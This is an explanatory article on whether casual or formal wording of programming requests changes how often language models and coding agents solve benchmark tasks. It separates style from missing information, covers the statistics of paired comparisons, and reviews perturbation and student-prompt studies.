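# How informal and formal writing affect language models on programming tasks

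## Formal and informal requests, and how their effect is measured

Large language models can write and repair programs from instructions in ordinary language. Many people type these instructions as they would in a chat with a colleague, but researchers mostly test the models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with carefully written descriptions. In *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) studied real requests to coding agents, language models that read files, run commands and edit code over many steps, and classed 87% of the requests as casual. If casual writing makes a model fail more often, benchmark scores overstate how well the model works for these users. The effect of casual writing is hard to isolate because casual messages also tend to be short, and short messages leave out information.

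### One bug, three messages

Suppose an app for shared expenses contains a function, `split_bill`, that divides a sum of money among several people, and the function has a fault. A user might report it formally:

> The function `split_bill` returns incorrect shares when the total is not divisible by the number of people. For a total of 1000 cents and three people, it returns 333, 333 and 333, leaving one cent unassigned. The function should assign the remaining cents, one each, to the first people in the list, so that the result is 334, 333 and 333.

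Or in the tone of a chat:

> so split_bill messes up if the total doesn't divide evenly. try 1000 cents for 3 people, you get 333, 333, 333 and a cent just vanishes. give the leftover cents, one each, to the first people in the list so it comes out as 334, 333, 333

Or in the same tone, with less in it:

> split_bill loses a cent when the total doesn't divide evenly, fix it

The formal report and the longer chat message have the same information content, meaning that they state the same facts and requirements. They differ in register, the variety of language a person uses in a given situation, and in particular in formality, which is how closely the vocabulary and phrasing resemble official or technical prose rather than everyday talk. For example, "returns incorrect shares" is formal, while "messes up" is informal.

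The one-line message is an underspecified request, meaning that it omits information a programmer needs to determine what the correct code must do. The spare cent could go to the first person, the last, or whoever paid the bill, and any of these would fix the loss. A sensible repair can therefore fail a test that accepts only 334, 333 and 333. The formal request "Please correct the loss of one cent in `split_bill` when the total is not divisible" leaves the same gap, so casual language is not the cause. An experiment that compares the formal report with the one-line message changes both style and information. Only the comparison between the formal report and the longer chat message measures a style effect, which is the change in success rate when the manner of writing changes and the information stays the same.

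Formality is also easy to confuse with typing errors, politeness and dialect. Typing errors can occur in any register, and one in a function name may also destroy information (the missing capitals in the chat messages above are a borderline case). Politeness varies separately: "pls fix, thanks!" is casual and polite, while "Correct this defect immediately" is formal and rude. Dialect varies by region or community rather than by situation, so a speaker of African American Vernacular English, for example, has both casual and careful ways of writing it.

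Kim and colleagues classed a request as casual if its vocabulary and expressions were casual. Two human annotators who applied this rule to real requests agreed on 82% of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.48 on a scale where 0 is pure chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so the boundary is unclear even to people. The team also recorded whether each request was a command, a statement or a question, how certain it sounded, and whether it used the first person. When they rewrote benchmark tasks to resemble real requests, they changed formality and these three properties together, so the effect they measured can't be attributed to formality alone.

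### How tests score code

Many different programs can correctly solve the same task, so comparing a program's text with a reference solution is a poor way to grade it. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) found that wrong programs often scored higher than right ones on BLEU, a measure of textual overlap with a reference solution. They instead ran the code against unit tests, each of which calls a function with a chosen input and checks the output. A program counts as correct if it passes every test. Because the tests check only what the code does, the same tests can score answers to both formal and casual descriptions of a task.

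The usual score is pass@1, the share of tasks for which a model's single attempt passes all the tests. It is a special case of pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model makes n attempts at a task and c of them are correct, Chen and colleagues estimate pass@k for that task as

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The fraction is the chance that all k chosen attempts are wrong. With k = 1 the expression shrinks to c/n, so a model that solves a task in 7 of 10 attempts has a pass@1 of 0.7 on it, and the benchmark score is the average over tasks.

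Chen and colleagues introduced this method together with HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems. The model receives the first line of a function, which gives its name and inputs, and a docstring, which is a short description inside the code that generally includes examples. The model writes the rest of the function, and an average of 7.7 tests per problem check the result. Leading models had passed 90% on HumanEval by 2024, according to *Agentic AI in the Software Development Lifecycle* (2026). At that level, better wording can raise the score only a little, and each problem is worth 0.6 percentage points (pp). The original tests were also lenient. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) describes a much stricter set that lowered pass@1 by up to 19.3%.

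MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems) contains 974 short Python tasks, usually described in one sentence. Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021), in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, had crowdworkers write the tasks and included three tests for each in the prompt. In this format, the prompt for the `split_bill` problem would show the answer 334, 333, 333, and a model could work out the rule from it even if the description were vague. Style therefore probably affects MBPP scores less than it would if the tests were hidden. Some tasks were still ambiguous (one description asked for the number of squares in a rectangle), and the team edited and checked 426 of them by hand. On 100 problems that exist in both versions, their model solved 63% before editing and 79% after. The editing also repaired function signatures and tests, so the 16-point gain is not purely an effect of the descriptions,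 but it gives an idea of how much a score can depend on a clear task.

SWE-bench takes its tasks from GitHub, a website where programmers share code and report faults as "issues". According to the survey *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), the builders looked for accepted code changes that fixed a reported issue and came with tests, and kept those whose tests failed before the change and passed after it. The agent receives the issue and the whole repository as it stood before the fix, and has to produce a patch, which is a set of edits to the files. Two groups of tests then run: tests that the original fix turned from failing to passing, and tests of older behaviour that should keep passing. The resolution rate is the share of tasks for which the patch passes both groups, with no partial credit. The paper that introduced the benchmark, *SWE-bench* (2023), labels a patch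 that fixes the issue but breaks something else "Breaking Resolved", and such a patch counts as a failure.

The agent does not see these tests, so the issue text has to contain enough information to satisfy them, and often it did not. According to OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, many descriptions in the original set allowed several valid readings while the tests covered only one. To fix this, OpenAI had professional developers review 1,699 tasks and in 2024 released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 with adequate descriptions and tests of suitable scope (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*). In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that 26 of the 500 tasks still had tests too weak to catch wrong patches. Of 584 patches that had passed on those tasks, 92 were wrong. The same weak tests apply to both wordings of a task, so they mostly obscure an effect of style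 rather than create one.

SWE-bench Pro has harder tasks from larger repositories and in several programming languages. It adds a list of requirements to every issue and, for some tasks, an interface that gives the names and inputs of the functions the tests will call. *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) includes an experiment in which the agents received only the problem statement. Both models tested, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, did markedly worse, because the tests accept a narrow range of solutions and the problem statement alone does not specify which. The register of the problem statement had not changed, so the loss came purely from missing information. An experiment on formality has to avoid this kind of loss.

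### Building variants and keeping the comparison fair

A variant is a rewritten task description that keeps the same correct solution and the same tests. Researchers obtain differently worded requests in four ways. Rule-based edits apply a fixed operation, such as replacing words from a list. They are easy to run and repeat, but rarely produce anything a person would type. Rewriting by people gives more natural text, but it takes longer and the writers may leave out details they find obvious. Rewriting by a language model is fast enough for hundreds of tasks, but the model may clarify or lose a point without anyone noticing. Collecting prompts that people wrote for their own use gives authentic casual language, but the task changes along with the wording, so these prompts are more useful as examples to guide rewriting than as one side of a comparison.

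However the variants are produced, the formal and casual requests must describe the same task and be checked with the same tests. The model and its scaffold (the software that gives it tools and feeds results back to it) must also stay the same. Keeping the information equal takes the most work. Kim and colleagues used a language model for the rewriting and instructed it to copy code, error messages and file paths exactly. They then had two annotators compare 100 of the rewritten tasks with their sources, and for 99 of them the annotators settled on the top score for preserving information. This is good evidence that nothing large was lost, but a reader who already knows the task may not notice small losses of emphasis or precision.

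The last condition is repeated runs, and the reason for it is easiest to see with numbers.

### A paired comparison with 200 tasks

Imagine an agent that attempts 200 tasks once with formal descriptions and once with casual ones.

| | Casual: solved | Casual: failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal: solved | 110 | 12 | 122 |
| Formal: failed | 10 | 68 | 78 |
| Total | 120 | 80 | 200 |

The resolution rate falls from 61% with the formal wording to 60% with the casual wording, but the outcome changes on 22 tasks. The model solves 12 of them only with the formal wording and 10 only with the casual wording.

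McNemar's test is the standard way to judge such a table, and *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a paper on a Yiddish language model, describes the exact version. The test ignores the 178 tasks with the same result under both wordings, since they don't show which wording is better. If wording makes no difference, each of the other 22 tasks is equally likely to flip either way, so the number of losses follows a binomial distribution with probability one half. The chance of 12 or more losses is about 0.416, and doubling it to allow for an equally uneven result in the other direction gives p ≈ 0.83. So if wording had no effect, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 10 would turn up in roughly five experiments out of six. For p to fall below the customary 0.05, the 22 flips would have to divide at least as unevenly as 17 to 5 (p ≈ 0.017). A split of 16 to 6, a loss of 5 pp, gives p ≈ 0.052, slightly above the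 threshold.

Pairing makes the comparison more precise, because each task's difficulty affects both wordings and largely cancels out. The standard error of the difference in this example is √(12 + 10 − (12 − 10)²/200) / 200, or about 2.3 pp, so the approximate 95% confidence interval runs from −5.6 to +3.6 pp. With two separate sets of 200 tasks and the same success rates, the interval would be about twice as wide.

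The casual wording may not have caused any of the 22 flips in the example, which are 11% of the tasks, because about as many results can change when the wording stays the same. *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of agents that build web applications, included two configurations that used the same model and differed only in a simulated user who stepped in after a failed first attempt. The first attempts should therefore have had the same results. The temperature, the setting that governs how much chance enters into the choice of each next token (a word or part of a word), was zero. Even so, 113 of 980 tasks, or 11.5%, passed in one configuration and failed in the other on the first attempt.

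If an agent solves a task with probability q, the outcome flips between success and failure across two runs under identical conditions with probability 2q(1 − q). This probability is one half for q = 0.5 and zero for q = 0 or 1, so the amount of noise depends on how many tasks have intermediate values of q. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several agents ten times each on SWE-bench Verified. One agent solved 52.9% of the tasks at least once in five attempts but only 15.5% all five times, so success depended on the run for 37.4% of the tasks. In one case, two runs at temperature zero were identical for 93 tokens. Then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check", their first commands differed, and only one run ended with a working patch. Rewording a prompt can cause the same kind of divergence even if formality is irrelevant,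 because it changes the text before the agent has produced anything. A sound experiment therefore also compares repeated runs of the formal wording, to test whether switching to the casual wording produces more flips than repetition alone.

Noise also affects the total score. Across the ten runs of each configuration, Bjarnason and colleagues saw gaps of 2.2 to 6.0 pp between the best and the worst. They calculate that, at the typical level of variation, an experimenter needs about 36 runs per agent to reliably detect a difference of 1 pp, 9 runs for 2 pp and 2 runs for 5 pp. More runs give a more precise estimate of the effect on the tested tasks, but they do not reduce the uncertainty about other tasks.

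Kim and colleagues ran every condition three times and counted a task as solved if at least two runs solved it. They then used the exact McNemar test to make eight comparisons of style. Eight independent tests at the 5% level have about a one-in-three chance of producing at least one false positive, so they applied Holm's correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by eight, the next smallest by seven, and so on. None of the eight differences was significant.

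That is weaker than a finding of no difference. In one of the eight, for the model DeepSeek V4 Pro on 189 requests for new features, the estimate was −2.1 pp with a 95% interval from −8.8 to +3.6. The data are consistent with a harmless change of wording, but also with a loss of nearly 9 points, which any user would notice. To show that wording makes no practical difference, a researcher has to state in advance how large a loss would matter, then gather enough data for the whole interval to lie inside that margin. With a margin of 2 pp, one run per wording and flips on 11% of tasks, this would take more than 1,000 tasks even if the observed difference were zero, which is more than twice the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

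## Small changes of wording in short programming problems

The first experiments on wording used short functions and rule-based edits, called perturbations, such as swapping two letters or replacing a word with a synonym. ReCode, a benchmark from 2023, applies 28 kinds of perturbation to HumanEval and MBPP. *CodeFort* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists four classes: changes to the docstring, function names, code syntax and code format. Only the docstring edits change the problem description, so only they are relevant to how people write requests.

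Many of the edits in this early work were close to random. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *NLPerturbator*, therefore set out to find edits that programmers recognise from practice. (This is a different Chen from the one who introduced HumanEval.)

### How NLPerturbator chose and applied its edits

The team collected 43 papers on the robustness of language models and drew up 25 categories of edit from these papers and their own experience. They then asked practitioners whether each category could occur when someone asks a model for code. Of the 57 respondents, 52 had used a model this way. The team kept the 18 categories for which "yes" was the most common answer. Support for these ranged from 96.2% for synonyms to 50.0% for both repeated words and swapped neighbouring words. Respondents rejected scrambled words, random characters inside a word ("func!ion") and a web address at the end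 of the request. The survey measured whether programmers find each edit plausible but not how often each edit occurs, so repeated words and synonyms count equally in the results, although one may be far more common.

A program then makes each type of edit. It finds the description in the prompt, counts the places where the edit could go, and changes a preset fraction of them, always at least one. For a typo, it replaces a letter with one next to it on the keyboard. It takes synonyms from WordNet, a database of related words. A paraphrasing model rewrites whole sentences, and an OpenAI model turns commands into questions.

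One HumanEval task is to write a function that keeps only the integers in a list. The table shows its description and six edited versions. The version with the extra capital letter comes from the paper, and the others apply the same kinds of edit to the same sentence.

| Edit | Description |
|---|---|
| None | Filter given list of any python values only for integers |
| Extra capital letter | Filter given List of any python values only for integers |
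| Keyboard typo | Filter given list of any python valyes only for integers |
| Dropped preposition | Filter given list any python values only for integers |
| Synonym | Filter given list of any python values only for whole numbers |
| Rephrased sentence | From a given list of any python values, keep only the integers |
| Command turned into a question | Can you filter given list of any python values only for integers? |

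The original sentence already lacks an article, so the baseline in these experiments is not always careful prose.

Two of the authors read every edited prompt. On HumanEval, they judged 94.0% of the automatic edits to be of the intended kind and 86.6% to look natural; on MBPP, the figures were 96.7% and 91.8%. Synonym replacements did worst, and only 21.3% of those on HumanEval looked natural. In one task about odd numbers, the program had replaced "odd" with "queer". The authors corrected the failures by hand before testing any model.

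Neither check directly measures whether the tasks kept their meaning. A programmer could probably still work out most of them, but that is a weaker guarantee than Kim and colleagues' rating of how much information their rewritten issues preserved.

### How much the scores fell

Chen and colleagues tested six open models with 6 to 15.5 billion parameters: InCoder, Code Llama, CodeGeeX2, CodeGen2.5, StarCoder and WizardCoder. Each model wrote 15 answers to every prompt. The prompts covered all of HumanEval and 427 hand-checked MBPP problems.

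The paper's abstract reports losses of up to 21.2%, and of 4.8% to 6.1% on average. These are percentages of the original score, and the averages cover only one category of edit, changing a command to a question. That change lowered the average pass@1 from 31.8% to 30.3% on HumanEval and from 47.1% to 44.2% on MBPP. The 21.2% loss is for one model, InCoder, which fell 4.1 pp on MBPP, from 19.7% to 15.6%, after the same change. Over all the edits, the average fell 0.9 pp on each benchmark, from 31.8% to 30.9% on HumanEval and from 47.1% to 46.2% on MBPP.

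The paper suggests that HumanEval suffers more because its descriptions are longer, averaging 47 words against 18. But its loss is larger only in relative terms, since both benchmarks lose the same number of points.

The question form did the most harm on MBPP. On HumanEval, keyboard typos (30.1%), rephrased sentences (30.0%) and stray spaces inside words (30.0%) did slightly more harm than questions, but the differences are too small to mean much.

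Most of the 18 categories introduce mistakes and leave the register alone. The next table sorts them into three groups and gives the average loss over the six models, calculated from the published scores. (The printed averages for synonyms don't match the scores of the individual models, so the calculation uses the latter.)

| Group | Categories | Loss on HumanEval | Loss on MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
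| Typing errors: typos, stray spaces, doubled or swapped words | 10 | 1.0 pp | 0.5 pp |
| Grammar: dropped articles and prepositions, wrong verb forms or parts of speech | 5 | 0.5 pp | 1.0 pp |
| Wording: synonyms, rephrased sentences, questions | 3 | 1.3 pp | 1.5 pp |

Wording appears to matter a little more than errors, but much of this comes from the question form. Without that form, the loss from wording on MBPP would be about 0.8 percentage points.

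Even the wording group is a poor measure of formality. The synonym edit can change "find" to the more formal "locate", and one of the paper's own rephrasings replaced "Write" with "Develop". The question form is closest to how people chat, but it changes politeness and sentence type and keeps the technical vocabulary.

The harm from wording tasks as questions may also depend on the kind of model. Several of the six models mainly continue existing code, where a docstring is seldom a question. WizardCoder, which was trained to follow instructions, scored 43.9% on HumanEval with commands and 44.0% with questions. On MBPP, it scored one point lower with questions. One MBPP task was to find whether the parity of a number is odd. WizardCoder answered the command correctly, but when the same task began "Can you write", its code returned True for even numbers and False for odd ones.

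A single example like this proves little, since answers also vary from run to run. The paper opens with another, in which StarCoder has to write code that counts the distinct characters in a string regardless of case. Its code converted the string to lower case first when given the original description, but left out that step when the word "it" was doubled, even though the prompt still contained an example in which "xyzXYZ" has three distinct characters.

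The same caution applies to small differences in the scores. WizardCoder's HumanEval score rose from 43.9% to 44.7% when the prompts contained typos and extra spaces. These errors are very unlikely to have helped, so a difference of about one point for a single model may well be noise. The team also compared every category of edit with the same set of answers to the original prompts. If those answers happened to be slightly better than usual, all the edits would look harmful. Still, the edits most likely lowered scores slightly on average, because most categories lowered the scores of most models.

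### Java, C++ and JavaScript

The studies so far used Python. *A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation* (Rabbi, Ding and Yang, 2025) extended ReCode's edits to Java, C++ and JavaScript. The researchers tested six models on the HumanEval problems, with more than 700 tests per problem instead of about seven. Ten of their edits change the description. For every edit, they made five altered versions of each problem.

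Their main score counts a problem as solved only if the model solves all five versions. By this rule, Magicoder, a model with about 7 billion parameters, fell from 63% to 42% on Java when the description changed, and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B fell from 60% to 35% on JavaScript. These losses look far larger than those in NLPerturbator, but part of them comes from the rule itself, which requires five successes where the original prompt needed only one. A model that solves a problem 90% of the time whatever the wording would solve all five versions with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59%. The comparison therefore counts ordinary variation between answers as an effect of wording.

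Rabbi and colleagues also report a more lenient score, which requires three successes out of five. On this score, the two models lost 3 to 8 pp, depending on the language. No language was consistently the most fragile. Under the strict rule, Magicoder lost the largest share of its score on JavaScript, while Qwen2.5-Coder did so on Java. Larger models weren't reliably more robust than smaller ones.

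The strict rule also makes it hard to compare the edits with each other. Translating a description into another language and back gives fairly fluent text, and Magicoder solved 46% of the Java problems after this edit, compared with 36% after synonym replacement. But back-translation often produces the same text five times, so the model gets fewer distinct prompts that it could fail on.

Some of the edits also resemble real writing less than their names suggest. For example, the future-tense edit turned "start with a given prefix" into "will start with a will give prefix". Two annotators rated the similarity of 300 pairs of prompts at about 0.95 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, but their agreement was poor, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.06 and 0.26. Later work on African American Vernacular English found that rule-based edits can understate the effect of rewriting by people, so these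 edits don't necessarily overstate the problem.

### Older and newer models

Early evidence suggested that sensitivity to the form of a prompt declines as models improve. *Exploring the Robustness of Large Language Models for Solving Programming Problems* (Shirafuji, Watanobe and colleagues, 2023) tested four models on 40 beginner problems in five layouts, including raw HTML, plain text and Markdown. Each model wrote 100 programs for each problem in each layout. The words stayed almost the same, so the experiment tested presentation rather than register.

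| Model | Lowest share of correct programs | Highest share of correct programs |
|---|---|---|
| CodeGen | 9.2% | 11.7% |
| Codex | 30.9% | 39.9% |
| InstructGPT | 72.0% | 75.9% |
| ChatGPT | 88.6% | 90.1% |

Each figure is based on 4,000 programs, so chance can't explain the nine-point range for Codex. ChatGPT's range of 1.5 points is small enough to ignore in practice. CodeGen's range is also small in points, but it is about a quarter of CodeGen's lowest score, and other changes to the prompt moved its score between 2.7% and 17.4%.

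One of those further tests suggests why the older models were so sensitive. When Shirafuji and colleagues presented the description as a series of code comments instead of a docstring, Codex's score fell from 39.9% to 27.9%. In many of the failures, it kept writing comments and never attempted a solution. InstructGPT and ChatGPT were further trained with human feedback to follow requests, which probably makes them less likely to continue a prompt in this way. ChatGPT may also have seen some of the problems in training, as Shirafuji and colleagues point out, and remembered solutions would make it look more robust than it is.

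All the models in these experiments are now old. The best model in NLPerturbator solved 44% of HumanEval with the original descriptions, less than half the share that leading models solved by 2024. The newest model Rabbi and colleagues tested, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, dates from 2024 and is small. The sizes of the losses are therefore a poor guide to how much a model that someone would choose in 2026 would lose. Kim and colleagues used recent models, but they tested agents on whole repositories, not single functions.

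### Training on altered prompts and repairing them

Researchers have tried two remedies, changing the model and changing the prompt. To change the model, Zhang and colleagues further trained three sizes of CodeGen on a mixture of ordinary code and altered copies of it. Ordinary training rewards a model for predicting each next token, so a model trained on typos may learn to write them. Their method, CodeFort, therefore leaves unnatural altered tokens out of the training loss, the quantity that training is meant to reduce. It also penalizes the model when its predictions after the altered text differ from those after the original.

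The team scored each problem by the worst outcome over ten altered versions. Averaged over the three model sizes, this pass rate was 21.74% with CodeFort, up from 14.79% for the same models further trained on ordinary code alone. Most of the gain came from edits to code, such as renamed variables, where the rate rose by 17.94 percentage points, compared with 3.29 points for edits to the description.

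The largest model shows how much of the improvement needs altered prompts at all:

| CodeGen-6B | Original descriptions | Worst of ten altered descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 36.0% | 12.8% |
| After training on ordinary code | 40.1% | 20.2% |
| After CodeFort | 37.9% | 23.1% |

Training on ordinary code raised the model's score on altered descriptions by 7.4 percentage points, and CodeFort raised it by another 2.9 points. But on the original descriptions, the model scored 2.2 points lower with CodeFort than after ordinary training.

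The second remedy is to have a model correct the description before it writes the code. Rabbi and colleagues had Magicoder correct grammar, spelling and typos without deleting any information, then prompted it with the corrected description. This fixed some failures but also caused new ones.

| Language | Newly solved after repair | Newly failed after repair | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | 6.4% | 4.3% | 2.1 pp |
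| Java | 7.4% | 5.8% | 1.6 pp |
| JavaScript | 11.7% | 4.6% | 7.1 pp |

Some of these changes would probably have occurred if Magicoder had answered the unrepaired prompt a second time. Repair worked better for surface errors than for changes of wording, as one would expect from an instruction to correct mistakes. A model can restore "Filher" to "Filter", but it can't determine which word a plausible synonym replaced or supply a requirement that the user never stated. A casual request with correct spelling and grammar contains nothing for this kind of repair to fix.

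## Prompts written by beginning programmers

Beginners' prompts differ from benchmark descriptions in style and content. Beginners may call a string (a piece of text) a "word" or a list a "set of brackets", and they often leave out steps that the code needs. Either habit could explain why their prompts fail. *Substance Beats Style* (Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examined the two explanations separately on real student prompts and concluded that missing information matters far more than vocabulary.

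Lucchetti and colleagues report that the 120 beginners studied in *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other* (Nguyen, Babe and colleagues, 2024) saw wording as a key barrier. If the students were right, a tool could solve the problem simply by correcting their terms.

### How the students wrote their prompts

The prompts come from *StudentEval* (2023), for which Babe, Nguyen and colleagues recruited 80 students at three US institutions. All the students had completed one programming course. Each worked on 8 of 48 problems, most of them from introductory course material. For each problem, the student saw the first line of a function and a few example calls with their correct results, but no description. The student had to work out what the function should do and describe it in English. A website sent the description and the first line, without the examples, to Codex, an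 OpenAI model. It then ran the resulting code and showed the student which tests had failed. The student could then edit the description or move on.

Beginning programmers wrote 1,749 prompts. Only 187 of their 637 first attempts (29%) worked. Codex had solved every problem from an expert's description, so the problems were not too hard for the model. It could rarely infer the solution from the function name alone, succeeding about 5% of the time on average when given no description.

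### Why the link between vocabulary and success proves little

Babe and colleagues first looked for words associated with success. They had StarCoderBase, an open model from 2023, write 200 programs for each prompt, and used regression to compare prompts with and without certain words. Prompts that contained "return" (p < 0.0001) or "list" (p = 0.02) did better. Prompts that contained "array", other programming languages' term for something much like a Python list, did slightly worse (p = 0.053).

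Prompts that use the right terms may succeed more often only because students who know the terms also tend to know what a description needs, so these results don't show that learning the terms would help. Suppose that complete prompts succeed 80% of the time and incomplete ones 20%, whatever they call a list. Suppose also that 80 of 100 complete prompts use the word "list", but only 20 of 100 incomplete ones do. The prompts with "list" then succeed 68% of the time and the others 32%, although the word has no effect. The regression allowed for some problems being harder than others, but not for differences between students, so it can't rule this out.

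### Swapping one term at a time

The direct way to test a word's effect is to change it and leave the rest of the prompt alone. Lucchetti and colleagues chose 12 programming concepts, including strings, lists, loops and returning a value. Two programming teachers marked all 4,262 expressions that students had used for these concepts. They did this partly by hand because the same word can play different roles. For example, "convert" is an instruction in some prompts and the name of the function in others.

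The team then chose 65 replacements from the students' vocabulary, some standard and some not. They substituted each one for every expression of the same concept, matching the original's tense, number and capitalization. For example, "Convert the input into integers" became "Convert the input into whole numbers".

They applied the swaps to each student's first and last prompt on each problem, 953 prompts in total. Three models from 2024 wrote 200 programs for every version of a prompt: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o mini. The preprint Lucchetti and colleagues released in October 2024 covers only the two Llama models. The table gives the percentage-point change in pass@1 for prompts that contained the original word.

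| Original | Replacement | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| string | word | −3 | −1 | −2 |
| string | set of characters | −8 | −8 | −15 |
| return | output | −3 | −2 | −2 |
| return | display | −11 | −8 | −20 |
| return | print | −19 | −21 | −48 |

The most harmful swaps change the prompt's meaning. A function that prints a value shows it on the screen, while a function that returns a value passes it back to the code that called it. The tests check only the returned value, so "print" is the wrong instruction. Replacing "list" with "set" lowered Llama 8B's score by 12 points and GPT-4o mini's by 19, probably because a set is a different Python data type. These losses come from the change in meaning rather than style. When the replacement kept roughly the same meaning, as "output" does for "return", scores fell by 3 points or less.

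The swaps in the other direction support this reading. Where students had written "print", changing it to "return" raised GPT-4o mini's score by 23 points, but changing it to the vague "produce" raised it by 25. The gain therefore seems to come from removing the wrong instruction, not from adding the technical term. (Some of these figures may rest on few prompts.)

The experiment also shows that the earlier correlation between "return" and success is partly causal, because the word rules out printing. The disadvantage of "array" is probably not causal, since replacing students' terms for a list with "array" had no reliable effect on any of the three models.

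Lucchetti and colleagues also report that switching to standard terms produced no reliable gain for any concept. Results in their appendix contradict this for GPT-4o mini, whose score rose with "list" (p = 0.004), "return" (p = 0.014) and "typecast" (converting a value to another type, p = 0.0003). But with 195 comparisons (65 replacements in each of three models), about ten would fall below 0.05 by chance alone. The results for "list" and "return" are therefore weak evidence, though the result for "typecast" is harder to dismiss.

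The comparison may also understate the benefit of standard terms. Substituting "list" does not change a prompt that already contains "list", and the published figures suggest that the analysis included such prompts, which would shrink any measured gain. So correcting a beginner's vocabulary probably helps a little in some cases, but it would not fix most failed prompts. More technical wording can even make results worse. The phrase "execute a for loop with" reliably lowered the scores of both Llama models, perhaps because programmers seldom write it.

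### Tracing the missing facts

The second analysis follows each student's successive prompts on the same problem. For 33 problems, four annotators who had taught Python used the successful prompts and the experts' descriptions to list the "clues", the pieces of information that describe what the function must do. They then recorded which clues each student's first prompt contained and how each later edit changed them. This gave 290 sequences of prompts.

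One of the problems, `total_bill`, is to compute the cost of a list of groceries, each with a name, a quantity and a price. The function has to multiply quantity by price, add up the results, apply the sales tax and round to two decimal places. One student's first prompt covered everything except the rounding. In the first test, the correct answer is 15.44 but the unrounded total is 15.4401, so the code failed. The student then added a sentence saying that if the number was longer, the code should "shorten it to two decimal places". The new code passed, although the added sentence didn't contain the word "round".

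Another student made four attempts at the same problem and never solved it:

| Attempt | What the student changed | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First description | Multiplying price by quantity; rounding |
| 2 | "tax" became "taxes" | Multiplying price by quantity; rounding |
| 3 | Added where in each list the prices and taxes are | Multiplying price by quantity; rounding |
| 4 | Added that the amount purchased is multiplied by the price | Rounding |

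This student seems to have misread the examples at first, because the early prompts treat the two numbers for each item as a price and a tax. Better vocabulary would not have corrected that mistake. The student corrected it in the fourth prompt but then gave up. Many other students who reached the same point succeeded by adding the rounding.

Across all the problems, final prompts with every clue succeeded far more often than those with at least one missing:

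| Model | All clues present | At least one clue missing |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 90% | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 16% |
| GPT-4o mini | 86% | 46% |

The paper calls the last model GPT-4o here, but lists only GPT-4o mini among the models it tested. The Codex figures are less informative than the others because students stopped as soon as Codex produced working code. The preprint, with 303 sequences, gives different Codex figures of 86% and 40%.

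For the three newer models, the gap is 36 to 41 points, more than ten times the loss from a swap that keeps the meaning. But the evidence for the gap is weaker, because the swaps were an experiment, while the clue counts are another correlation, open to the same objection as the one between vocabulary and success. Students who include every clue may also write more clearly in other ways. The annotators also drew the clues partly from prompts that had worked, which favours the result. GPT-4o mini's 46% does not fit the paper's claim that prompts with missing clues "almost always fail". A model can sometimes infer a missing fact, for example from an informative function name.

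The edits are better evidence, since they compare a student's prompt with the same student's previous one. Some students went in circles, meaning that an edit brought back a set of test results they had already seen. These students eventually solved the problem 30% of the time, compared with 72% for the others. About 90% of the edits made while going in circles involved missing clues, and two-thirds only reworked existing clues or changed no information. Of the 44 sequences that broke out of a circle, 13 did so with an edit that added a new clue, 20 with one that reworded or added detail to an existing clue, and 7 with a trivial edit. The annotators used the same label for rewording and adding detail, so some of those 20 edits may have changed only the style.

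A few prompts failed even though they contained every clue. In one problem, the function has to return the names of physicists in order of graduation year. Codex's program for one student's prompt discarded the years and then sorted the names alphabetically. The student's later, successful prompt differed only by a comma. The comma may have made the sentence clearer, but Codex wrote just one program per attempt, so the later success may have been luck. Babe and colleagues found that a single prompt, which had worked for the student on the first try, led StarCoderBase to write at least seven functions with different behaviour.

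### Other programmers, longer tasks and newer models

The experiment on wording changed one concept at a time. A typical prompt contained three technical terms, and the rest of the prompt, including missing capitals and chatty phrasing, stayed as the student wrote it. The result therefore covers only vocabulary, which is one part of register. Several small losses could add up if a whole prompt became more casual, but Lucchetti and colleagues did not test this. They took their replacements from students at selective US institutions, so learners with less English might use other terms, which could have different effects.

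The tasks are short functions, and the annotators usually needed three to eight clues for each. The model receives only the description and the function's first line, so it has to guess anything the student omits. A coding agent can look up some missing facts in the repository, so an incomplete request may do less harm there, but a real repair can also depend on many more facts.

Experienced programmers leave things out too. *Understanding and supporting how developers prompt for LLM-powered code editing in practice* (2025) describes a developer who asked an editing tool based on Google's Gemini to "fill result vector" without giving the vector's type. The tool made the wrong edit, but a prompt that named the type produced the right one. Experienced programmers are probably better than beginners at finding out what they left out, though. Zi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *I Would Have Written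 My Code Differently*, gave 32 beginners code written by a model and found that they struggled to understand it. A student who can't follow the code will have trouble seeing what the prompt left out.

The students wrote their prompts for Codex in early 2023, and the newest models in *Substance Beats Style* date from mid-2024. With a current chat model, students would receive different code and would probably edit their prompts differently. The results for the three 2024 models also don't suggest that every problem with wording fades as models improve. GPT-4o mini handled missing clues best, but it lost more than twice as many points as either Llama model when "print" replaced "return". This may be partly because it had more correct answers to lose, and it may also have followed the wrong instruction more closely.

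## Programming problems rewritten in African American Vernacular English

African American Vernacular English (AAVE) is a dialect with its own grammar, not an informal way of writing standard English. It is also called Black English or African American Language (*My LLM might Mimic AAE*, 2025). *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation* gives two examples of the dialect's consistent patterns: "she at work", which leaves out "is", and "he be running", in which "be" marks a habitual action. An experiment on AAVE therefore does not directly measure the effect of formality.

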